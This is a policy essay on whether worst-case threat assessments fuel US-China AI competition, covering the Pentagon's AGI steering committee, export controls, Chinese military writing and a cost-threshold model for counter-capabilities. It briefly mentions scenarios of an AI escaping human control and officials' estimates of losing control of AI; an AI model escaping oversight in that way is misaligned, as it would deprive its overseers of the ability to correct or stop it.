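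This brings the first three of the five steps close together, because the same committee assesses the threat, proposes the response and estimates the resources needed. The Pentagon's chief financial officer is a member, which could improve decisions because the people who want the money have to sit with those who control it. The arrangement could also make it easier for an exaggerated threat to lead to a programme. None of the six duties requires the committee to ask how China might interpret the Pentagon's own adoption of AI.

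Other American plans are moving quickly. In June 2026, an amendment filed in the U.S. House (2026) proposed a Pentagon "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security. In September, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

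A new Super Intelligence Force is to carry out the accord with six leading developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Clayton is one of the force's four leaders, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority.

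*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that its mission and existing programmes stayed the same. A Chinese analyst who saw only the new name might reasonably think the Pentagon had started a programme to build superintelligence.

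Dozens of current and former American officials put the risk of losing control of AI at 10 percent or more in a survey reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department or still did. Officials who fear losing control of AI have a reason for restraint even if China is racing.

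### Sorting the recommendations

To see whether such exercises usually call for racing, the table below sorts their recommendations into four kinds:

- **International restraint** covers limits that countries agree on, and the talks, monitoring and research cooperation that make those limits possible.
- **Passive defence** covers stronger computer security, warning systems, emergency plans and safety rules at home.
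- **Faster adoption** covers efforts to spread AI, along with the skills and computing power to use it.
- **Offence or sabotage** covers tools or plans for attacking or disabling someone else's AI.

The last column covers all other recommendations, such as income support for people who lose their jobs. Each recommendation counts once, by its main purpose, except the Ottawa item that combines limits on military AI with sabotage protocols. That item counts under both, so its row adds up to 35.

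The Ottawa figures come from the detailed list of 11 steps and 23 bets, because the executive summary repeats much of it. For comparison, the table includes *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers outside government. It examines three emergencies: an AI that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. The table leaves out RAND's crisis games, which mainly test how players handle an emergency.

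| Exercise | Total | International restraint | Passive defence | Faster adoption | Offence or sabotage | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian risk inventory, 2023 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| GO-Science, 2023 scenarios | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | 34 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Policy Horizons Canada, 2026 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
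| GO-Science, 2026 scenarios | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| *US steering committee's duties* | *6* | *0* | *1* | *2* | *0* | *3* |

The exercises make 47 recommendations, excluding the American committee's duties, which Congress ordered. Of these, 20 call for passive defence, 16 for international restraint, four for faster adoption and one for sabotage. Worst-case exercises on AI therefore do not usually recommend racing, at least in public.

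Another reader would code some items differently, but a few such changes would not make racing a common recommendation. The Ottawa list includes an ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating superintelligence until there is evidence that people can control it. This item counts as restraint because the suggested means is international cooperation, but a government might use force to impose such a ban. Counting it as offensive would raise that category's total to two. The British advice on AI skills could move from adoption to defence because its aim is safe use.

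Counting the proposals also gives each one equal weight, though some matter more than others. A rival that discovered one sabotage programme would not be much reassured by 16 proposals for cooperation, especially if nobody had acted on them. Faster adoption is not always a form of racing either, since a government may want hospitals to use AI only to help patients. However, Cass-Beggs and da Mota do list falling behind competitors as a security risk.

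Unlike the other rows, the American row contains no international restraint. It emphasises adopting AI and studying adversaries. One explanation is that Congress was writing instructions for a defence ministry, which does not negotiate treaties by itself. Another is that the United States could win a race, so its planners may be less interested in restraint. The table includes only one American body, which is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

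### What governments did afterwards

Britain's use of its scenarios is the best documented, but it is unclear what changed as a result. GO-Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 set to test their policies and that it is in regular demand, but does not name a policy that a department altered. The government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, the month of the summit for which officials had prepared the scenarios. The institute mainly tests AI models, which counts as passive defence. The timing suggests that the scenarios may have contributed, but ministers had been discussing AI safety for months and the scenarios were only one part of that work. GO-Science's own risk paper drew on research and interviews that began in April.

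Canada seems to have taken up only the least controversial part of the Ottawa list. According to *Policy Forum Politique* (2026), its June 2026 AI strategy focuses on the economic benefits of adoption and calls for some sovereign capabilities, but does not address security or military questions. The publication asked four experts, including da Mota, what the government should consider. The strategy is some evidence that a severe scenario can leave public policy almost unchanged. It is weak evidence that the workshop encouraged adoption, since Canada had economic reasons to want that anyway.

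Canadian politicians have shown more interest. Over thirty members of parliament and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority, according to *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider when thinking about AI?*. They could cite the Ottawa workshop in support, but that does not show the workshop persuaded them.

There is no public sign that any of these exercises led a government to build an offensive AI capability. The NSA's work with Mythos came closest to such a capability, but nothing links that work to a scenario workshop.

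### What the public does not see

Published exercises may give a misleading picture of the classified ones. A government that invites a think tank to co-host a workshop and publish the results probably wants public discussion, and cooperation is an easy subject to discuss publicly. An agency planning to sabotage a Chinese data centre would not publish the plan. Government planning as a whole therefore probably includes more offensive recommendations than the one found in published exercises, though outsiders cannot tell how many more.

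The bias may also be in the opposite direction for some proposals. Outside experts can recommend a worldwide ban on superintelligence without having to negotiate it, while officials writing in secret for a minister might recommend only what they could carry out. Classified exercises could then include fewer proposals for international restraint and fewer dramatic proposals of any kind.

Secrecy affects ordinary research too. The AI Security Institute at first shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies, and published its first report on general trends only after evaluating more than 30 models. The American steering committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It must publish the unclassified part of its report but may put the rest in a classified annex. If the public part discusses adoption and defence while the annex contains the plans for countering China's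 AI, a count like the one above would leave out the plans that matter most to a rival.

The Canadian inventory of 2023 gives a little evidence of internal work, because it was for official use only until a public inquiry into foreign interference released it. It contains no call to race. But it was never classified, so it is weak evidence of what Canada's agencies write in secret. The inventory does predict that AI will create opportunities as well as challenges for Canadian and allied intelligence operations, but it doesn't explain what those opportunities are.

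## How much of the US-China AI competition comes from threat assessments?

American assessments of China helped lead to the export controls on advanced chips, and those controls pushed China to speed up its own chip industry. This is the best-documented AI example of the five steps, although China had already been building that industry for decades. Threat assessments explain much less of the rest of the competition. Most of the spending is by American companies trying to beat each other, and China's government mainly wants AI for its economy.

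### The 2021 commission

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In 2021 the commission warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within ten years if trends did not change, according to ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. The commissioners told the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it" in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of their final report.

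In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They wanted this spending partly because of China, but also because they expected criminals and terrorists to use AI and thought American agencies were far too slow to adopt it.

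Calling China a peer was partly right. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022, but that China's best models still trailed America's by several months or more (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The commission's ten-year warning runs to 2031, so nobody can test it yet. It will be hard to test even then, because the US government changed its policy and officials can say that the change kept America ahead.

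The commission's influence is clearest in export controls. It recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of both that equipment and the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites WIRED reporting that credits the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and Ben Buchanan, whose book on the cybersecurity dilemma explains how defensive measures frighten rivals. The administration therefore knew of this theory when it imposed the controls.

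Transformer, an AI news site, has a stake in this story. The article draws on a paper arguing against the race narrative that its writer co-authored, and the site's main funder also funded the research centre where several of these officials had worked. But the recommendations and the officials' careers are publicly documented.

The effect on military budgets is less certain. The commission wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, but the Pentagon's request a little more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Companies were also pressing for an increase. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

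Wang's figure does not fit company spending. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2025, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend $53 billion over three years. Military spending is harder to compare because China keeps most of it secret. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) estimated from 343 published Chinese military contracts that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly in line with American spending at the time.

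### A Manhattan Project without a German bomb

In November 2024 another advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed a much larger effort. The top recommendation in its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI companies would get multiyear government contracts, and their suppliers would have to fill the project's orders ahead of almost everyone else's. The commissioners reasoned that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour.

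The commissioners' own findings gave little support to the idea of a race to AGI. They judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success". They said China wanted AI for economic growth and for military uses such as drones and data processing. AGI appears only in the passages that recommend the American project. Even so, one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a large defence software contractor.

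Independent evidence mostly contradicts Helberg. China's national plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would probably require. Chan testified that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, though DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve it. A secret programme is possible, but it would need a great many chips, and Chinese developers are short of them.

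The commissioners could reply that America should want AGI first whether or not anyone else is trying to build it. If AGI gave its owner a lasting military advantage, waiting for proof of a Chinese programme might mean waiting too long. The scientists who urged Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb reasoned similarly about Germany. But they had good grounds to think German physicists were working on a bomb, whereas China's published plans focused on goals other than AGI.

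The recommendation seems to have had little effect by itself. The closest Congress came to acting on it in the following year was ordering the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, which has to study AGI, not build it. Chinese state media didn't treat the proposal as the main news either. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published by China Daily's Hong Kong edition, opened with the commission's trade proposals and quoted experts who thought the document made Washington look weak. State media may play down what worries their government, so the article is poor evidence of what officials thought.

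### The Pentagon's reasons in 2025 and 2026

For twenty-five years, Congress has required the Department of Defense to report on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The latest edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), states that Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American language models in 2024, and that such models could help with hacking, military decisions and propaganda. It also states that the PLA is still working out how to fight with AI, and that China lags in the most advanced chips.

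These claims hold up well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that the performance gap fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Chan's estimate of several months or more is less dramatic but also supports them. The report's pages on AI do not inflate the threat, whatever one thinks of its warnings about Taiwan. The preface even includes a reassurance to Beijing: "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China."

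DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) discusses these findings alongside GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The platform opened earlier in the same month as the report's release, so the published report cannot have prompted the launch. Officials may have seen drafts, but nothing in the article suggests that drafts influenced the decision.

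On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the strategy and two other memoranda as an agenda for "wartime-speed" AI adoption. The strategy sets up seven projects, including AI agents to help plan and carry out attacks, a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and an effort to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

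Hegseth wrote of a "race" and once of an "AI arms race", but he never named China. He described the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. Under the heading "AI Model Parity", he ordered the Pentagon to field new models within 30 days of their public release so that the armed forces would keep up with American companies.

He did mention adversaries. One project is meant to keep the United States ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", and New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance* quotes him as wanting dominance "so no adversary can exploit this technology". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* calls the memo partly a response to China's military build-up. The memo's public text does not support that claim, though it is a reasonable guess and the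 classified annex may support it.

Other officials do name China, usually while saying that America is ahead. Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) opens with clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026) that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, warned in August that China could overtake the United States and endanger its military and economic superiority.

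The fear of losing a lead in AI is harder to disprove than the missile gap was. Politicians claimed then that the Soviet Union was already ahead, and satellite photographs could show that it wasn't, but photographs can't show whether a country will fall behind later. McNamara had the same difficulty in 1961 with the missiles the Soviet Union might build in the future.

### The Third Offset, AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

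Chinese military writers studied American programmes and cited them as a reason to act. In November 2014 the Pentagon announced what became known as the Third Offset, a plan to use robotics, autonomy and AI to offset the growing missile forces of China and Russia. The first two offsets were nuclear weapons in the 1950s and precision weapons in the 1970s. The plan's chief promoter was Robert Work, later vice chair of the 2021 commission.

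Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) draws on a large body of Chinese military writing. It found that American initiatives, including the Third Offset, had strongly influenced early PLA thinking about AI, and that Chinese strategists feared falling a technological generation behind. This is good evidence for the fourth step, in which a rival sees a programme as a threat. It is weaker evidence for the fifth, because journal articles do not show what the PLA would have bought without the American initiatives.

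It is also hard to say which country started the competition, because each government can truthfully describe its own programme as a response to the other, depending on the starting date it chooses. Work defended the Third Offset as an answer to Chinese missiles. China had built many of those missiles because it had seen American precision weapons destroy Iraq's army in 1991 and American aircraft carriers sail towards Taiwan in 1996.

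In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. The match did more than any other event to convince Chinese strategists of AI's military potential. Kania found that PLA thinkers took it as a sign that machines might outdo people at the kind of judgement commanders need. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the *New York Times* that it was a sort of "Sputnik moment" for the country. DeepMind had built AlphaGo for research and publicity, not in response to a threat assessment.

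In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's State Council published its national AI plan. The plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and notes that other major countries have made it a national strategy. It also aims for a domestic AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion at the time) by 2030 and promises better laws and ethical rules. Rivalry clearly helped motivate the plan, but most of its goals are those of an industrial policy.

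American officials and defence companies saw China's industrial plan as a challenge. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication, in particular to its goal of world leadership by 2030. The plan followed the Third Offset, an American defence strategy from 2014, and AlphaGo, a British-made game program. In 2021 came a warning co-signed by Robert Work, who had promoted the Third Offset. This looks like a spiral in which each country reacts to the other, although one of the strongest pushes came from AlphaGo's demonstration of what the technology could do.

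### Chip controls and China's response

China had state technology programmes long before the AI controls, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission traces them to fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers. China built an atomic bomb in 1964, started a national high-technology programme in 1986, and set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Its two largest chipmakers had been founded by 2000.

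Chan argues that American policy then "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped the telecoms company Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan and kept the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China, and the Biden administration added more controls in 2022 and 2023. Chinese documents support his account. In March 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. The controls did cut off products that Chinese companies were buying, though Beijing may use containment as an excuse for spending it already wanted.

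Chinese companies' growing share of China's AI chip market does not by itself show a build-up, because export controls also reduced Nvidia's sales. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of that market in 2025, whereas Nvidia, the American market leader, had 90 percent or more before 2023. Suppose Nvidia had been selling 90 chips for every 10 that Chinese companies sold. If the controls had cut Nvidia's sales to 14 and Chinese output had not changed, the Chinese share would still have risen to about 42 percent. Production plans are better evidence of a build-up. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers hope to raise output of advanced chips fivefold within two years.

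Four of the five steps fit this case well. American officials described a threat from Chinese AI and acted on it. China saw their action as a threat and built in response. It is much less clear that the officials had overrated the danger, since China's armed forces do want advanced chips. The American action was also unusual because the government withheld a product instead of building a weapon. The controls slowed Chinese AI in the short run, as intended, but Chan expects them to speed up the development of China's chip industry over a longer period.

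R. David Edelman, a former White House official who joined Chan on the podcast, asks whether the United States "created a self-fulfilling prophecy". He says Xi Jinping would have called for Chinese-made chips anyway, but might not have had enough support at home for such a costly programme without American pressure. Edelman adds that "we may never know". Answering the question would require records of the debates within the Chinese leadership, which are closed.

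### What China's armed forces cite now

China's 2019 defence white paper accuses the United States of "technological and institutional innovation in pursuit of absolute military superiority". It warns of "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap, and argues that China must therefore modernise faster. The Chinese government is here citing American programmes as a reason to build. But it also published the paper in English, and every defence ministry has to justify its budget, so the stated reason may be partly meant to persuade foreign readers or secure funding.

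The Pentagon's 2025 report describes a similar pattern. The PLA measures its plans and weapons against the United States, which it calls the "strong enemy", and Beijing believes both American parties are committed to containing China. But the report also lists aims that do not depend on American AI. China wants to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, to have a "world-class" military by 2049, and to use AI for social control at home. The PLA is also learning from both sides in Ukraine, whose use of AI and unmanned weapons would interest any army.

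The PLA has some reasons to want language models whatever the Pentagon is building. Its researchers have complained that they lack people who know foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda, according to an earlier Pentagon report quoted by DefenseScoop. Language models could fill that gap.

Planners who focus on their own weaknesses are more likely to be frightened than ambitious, and by this test China's motives look mixed. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's review of dozens of Chinese journal articles, found defence experts worried about China's shortcomings in data, sensors and testing. But the Pentagon reports that PLA leaders want "assassin's mace" weapons that would bring surprise and decisive victory. Neither finding is conclusive, because engineers describe shortcomings partly to get money to fix them, and a country that expects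 to fight a stronger enemy may seek surprise out of fear.

The most recent official Chinese warning was a September article by the minister of state security about the hacking ability of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. No public Chinese planning paper shows that a particular American military AI programme led the PLA to start one of its own.

### Money, growth and politics

Companies spend far more on AI than armed forces do. In April, Chan put the planned 2026 investment of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. By October, the companies' plans totalled about $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The Pentagon's request for its autonomous warfare group, mostly for drones and defences against them, was $54.6 billion, or about 7 percent of that total.

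American AI companies mainly compete with each other. The Wire China describes the race to AGI as one between American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Chan agrees that rivalry among American developers drives their enormous spending on computing power. Investors who hope to profit from AI would not lose interest if China slowed down.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate the Chinese threat. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules. Transformer retells a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In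 that case a company brought the threat claim to an intelligence agency, which reverses the first of the five steps.

Politicians find the threat useful too. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that companies and officials in both countries use the race to resist safety rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The US House passed the ban in 2025, but it did not become law. Looser rules can speed up AI development on both sides even if neither government builds a weapon.

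Economic growth is the strongest rival explanation for China's side of the competition. Chan's essay *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than AGI. His testimony lists these as efficiency, adoption, and the use of AI in physical machines such as robots and cars. China has huge factories and an ageing population, so automation is attractive whatever America does. In the podcast, Chan calls Chinese leaders "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they expect AI to transform the economy but are not betting on a machine that can do everything a person can.

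Some of these choices are reactions to American policy. Chinese developers focus on efficiency partly because export controls keep them short of chips. They also have much less capital than their American rivals, which would also encourage efficiency. China's goals therefore differ from America's but are partly shaped by American policy.

Prestige also matters to both governments, though it is harder to measure. China's leaders speak of national "rejuvenation" and want the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Hegseth's memo opens with an order to sustain American "dominance". A government that wants the prestige of being first will keep competing even if its rival poses no danger.

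Edelman thinks the idea of a race is mostly a "rationalization of policy" in the United States but is "more baked into the dynamic in China". If he is right, removing the American rhetoric would change less than its critics hope. Edelman's view is compatible with Chan's, because a government can be determined to win and still pursue a different goal from its rival's.

### Does talk of a race fulfil itself?

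The best evidence that American rhetoric adds to the competition comes from a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Sacks was there when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. By this account, the plan weakened the case for rules that might have slowed the competition. But this is a single remark, retold by Sacks, and nobody has shown that a Chinese rule changed as a result.

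Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, goes much further on less evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the idea that China would press on if America slowed down "complete BS". He may be right about AGI, which Chinese planners were not pursuing anyway, but he is probably wrong about chips and factory robots, which China has economic reasons to keep developing.

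Those who consider the threat real have solid evidence as well. Chinese hackers have broken into American power and water systems, and Beijing refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities on a large scale by collecting the models' answers. Chan rejects the idea of a single race but still wants to keep American chips from the PLA and preserve a lead in hacking ability. He says that if China had a model as good as Mythos first, it could try the model out on American defences. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* also rejects the idea of a simple sprint to AGI, but it describes at least five races instead, including one to bring AI into national security agencies.

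Whether the American response is proportionate therefore depends on the policy. Controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese weapons laboratories address a danger for which there is evidence, though they also encourage China to do without American suppliers. A crash programme to build AGI before China does would address a danger that the commission proposing it did not document. The argument for dropping safety rules is weaker still, because a dangerous American model would threaten Americans whichever country was ahead. That argument is also hard to reconcile with what Edelman, in a July episode of the Brookings podcast, calls the two countries' "mutual anxiety" about what AI could do to their security.

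### What the links rest on

| Link | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 2021 commission to the 2022 chip controls | Documents, and staff who moved into government |
| 2021 commission to larger Pentagon AI requests | Mostly timing; companies lobbied for the same thing |
| Pentagon's 2025 report to GenAI.mil | Timing alone, and the platform came first |
| China's build-up to Hegseth's AI strategy | Press interpretation; the public text does not name China |
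| Third Offset to PLA interest in AI | Chinese military writings, but no budgets |
| AlphaGo to China's 2017 plan | Testimony from advisers, and timing |
| Chip controls to China's faster chip programme | Chinese policy documents and production plans |
| US military AI to particular PLA programmes | General complaints in official papers |

Without the American threat assessments, companies would probably still be paying for new data centres, because they expect customers. The Pentagon would still buy commercial AI to save time and money, though probably more slowly. China would still put AI into its factories, and the PLA would still prepare for a war over Taiwan in which it expects to face American forces.

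Without threat assessments to make the security case, an American president could hardly have banned Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, one of its largest markets. Chinese companies would then have had less reason to buy from Huawei, and Beijing would have found it harder to justify the cost of replacing foreign suppliers. But Chinese developers would also have had far more computing power, and their models might now be level with America's. The competition could therefore have been friendlier but also closer.

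Without the Chinese threat, American AI safety law might also have been different. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test powerful models before release. Opponents warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", and the governor vetoed it. Without that argument, they would have had to rely on objections to the bill's cost. The governor might have vetoed it anyway, since much of the industry opposed it for that reason.

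Alarm about Chinese AI would also have persisted without threat assessments. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks immediately used it to defend the repeal of President Biden's AI safety order. He didn't need an intelligence report to do this, because anyone could download the model and see how good it was.

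## Can agencies prepare for the worst without provoking a race?

Agencies can prepare for many severe threats without alarming anyone, because defenses such as repaired software and stronger doors cannot be used to attack a rival. Preparation is harder when the best protection is also a weapon. Governments then need to know how their rivals will react, which they seldom ask, as well as how serious the threat is.

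### The case for assuming the worst

In late November 1941, American officials knew that a Japanese attack was coming and thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. Japan did attack Malaya and the Philippines, within hours of bombing Pearl Harbor. But because the officials had prepared for the most likely attack, they were not ready for the one that crippled their fleet.

American officials had warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages, but Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, showed that the evidence was scattered among several agencies. Some of it got lost among signs that Japan would attack Siberia or strike south, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations". Planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable",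 he wrote, in a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces. A danger that nobody has studied looks strange, so it seems unlikely, so nobody studies it. Tetlock's experts made the opposite mistake by studying scenarios until all of them seemed likely. Imagining a threat therefore helps only if the earlier estimate was too low.

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* lists imagination first among four kinds of failure revealed by the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it also contains good evidence that officials had imagined something close to the attack. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration described a possible "suicide hijacking operation" by Osama bin Laden's followers. They thought it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which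 a hijacked airliner would hit the Pentagon, then dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea. A week before the attacks, even Richard Clarke, the White House official who warned most insistently about al-Qaeda, wrote of hundreds of deaths rather than thousands.

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence developed a method for avoiding surprise attacks. Analysts think about how an enemy might strike, work out which signs would reveal the most dangerous plans, look for those signs, and recommend defences. The 9/11 Commission found that the agencies had hardly used this method against al-Qaeda, except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Analysts who had thought through an attack with airliners would soon have seen that the terrorists needed a suicidal pilot who could fly a large jet. The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui in August 2001, after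 he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, would then have meant much more to them. The CIA's director heard about the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but this led to no change.

These are strong reasons to study severe threats, but weaker reasons to build weapons against them. The commission thought a serious study of suicide hijacking could have led to stronger cockpit doors, air marshals on domestic flights, longer no-fly lists and better crew training. None of these would have frightened a foreign government. The commission was not arguing for defence alone, since it also criticised the narrow choice of military options that both presidents received. It also knew in hindsight which warnings mattered. Clarke told the commission that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of warnings. In July 2004,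 the same month the commission reported, Lord Butler's committee criticised British intelligence for the opposite error of overestimating the threat from Iraq.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that Washington should prepare for an AI crisis now, even though nobody knows how the technology will develop. They point out that events overturned the foreign policies of three presidents: the September 11 attacks for George W. Bush, the Arab revolutions for Barack Obama, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine for Joe Biden. In each case, officials had seen the underlying trends but had mostly not planned for the hardest outcomes.

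All three of the paper's examples are surprises that happened. It leaves out the bomber gap, the missile gap and Iraq's suspected weapons, where officials prepared for threats that never came. The title is also stronger than the argument, which is that policymakers should weigh competing AI strategies with "humility and caution". But the paper also calls for steps to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", which a rival would notice.

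### How likely must a threat be?

Suppose Northland is deciding whether to pay for a counter-capability. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss if it strikes, *e* the share of that loss that the capability would prevent, and *C* its cost. On average the capability saves *peL*, so it is worth building when *p* is greater than *C*/(*eL*). If the cost is 1, the loss is 100 and the capability would prevent half of it, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. Most worst-case planning relies on this reasoning, which is sound as long as nobody reacts to the new capability.

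Suppose that building also adds a chance *q* that Southland will build up its own forces, which would do Northland harm *D*. The threshold becomes (*C* + *qD*)/(*eL*). With *q* at 30 percent and *D* at 50, the threshold is 16/50, or 32 percent. The programme costs the same as before, but the threat must be sixteen times as likely to justify building it.

Here *q* is the chance that Southland builds up if Northland builds, minus the chance that it builds up if Northland does not. People who say that rivals build for their own reasons think Southland would build regardless, which would put *q* near zero and return the threshold to 2 percent. Believers in the deterrence model think *q* is negative. In this example, a programme that made Southland's build-up 2 percentage points less likely would be worth building even if the original threat did not exist.

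*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and a country can influence what its opponent does. The formula does not require certainty. If Southland is already 95 percent likely to build, Northland's decision can add at most 5 percentage points to that probability, and the threshold cannot exceed 7 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would reply that racing also creates dangers of its own, such as losing control of the AI. Those dangers belong in *C*, and if they are large enough, racing is a mistake whatever the rival does.

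A less effective defence can still be the better choice. The third option in the table is a pure defence that also costs 1, prevents only 30 percent of the loss, and adds a 2 percent chance of a reaction.

| Option | Threshold | Average gain if the threat is 10% likely | Average gain if it is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-capability, no added reaction | 2% | 4 | 24 |
| Counter-capability, 30% added chance of a reaction | 32% | −11 | 9 |
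| Weaker pure defence | 7% | 1 | 13 |

If Southland is likely to react, the counter-capability is better than the pure defence only when the threat is more than 70 percent likely. If Southland would build anyway, the counter-capability is always better. The choice depends as much on judging Southland as on judging the threat, and the margin for error is small. If the threat is 10 percent likely, the counter-capability is better only if *q* is below 8 percent.

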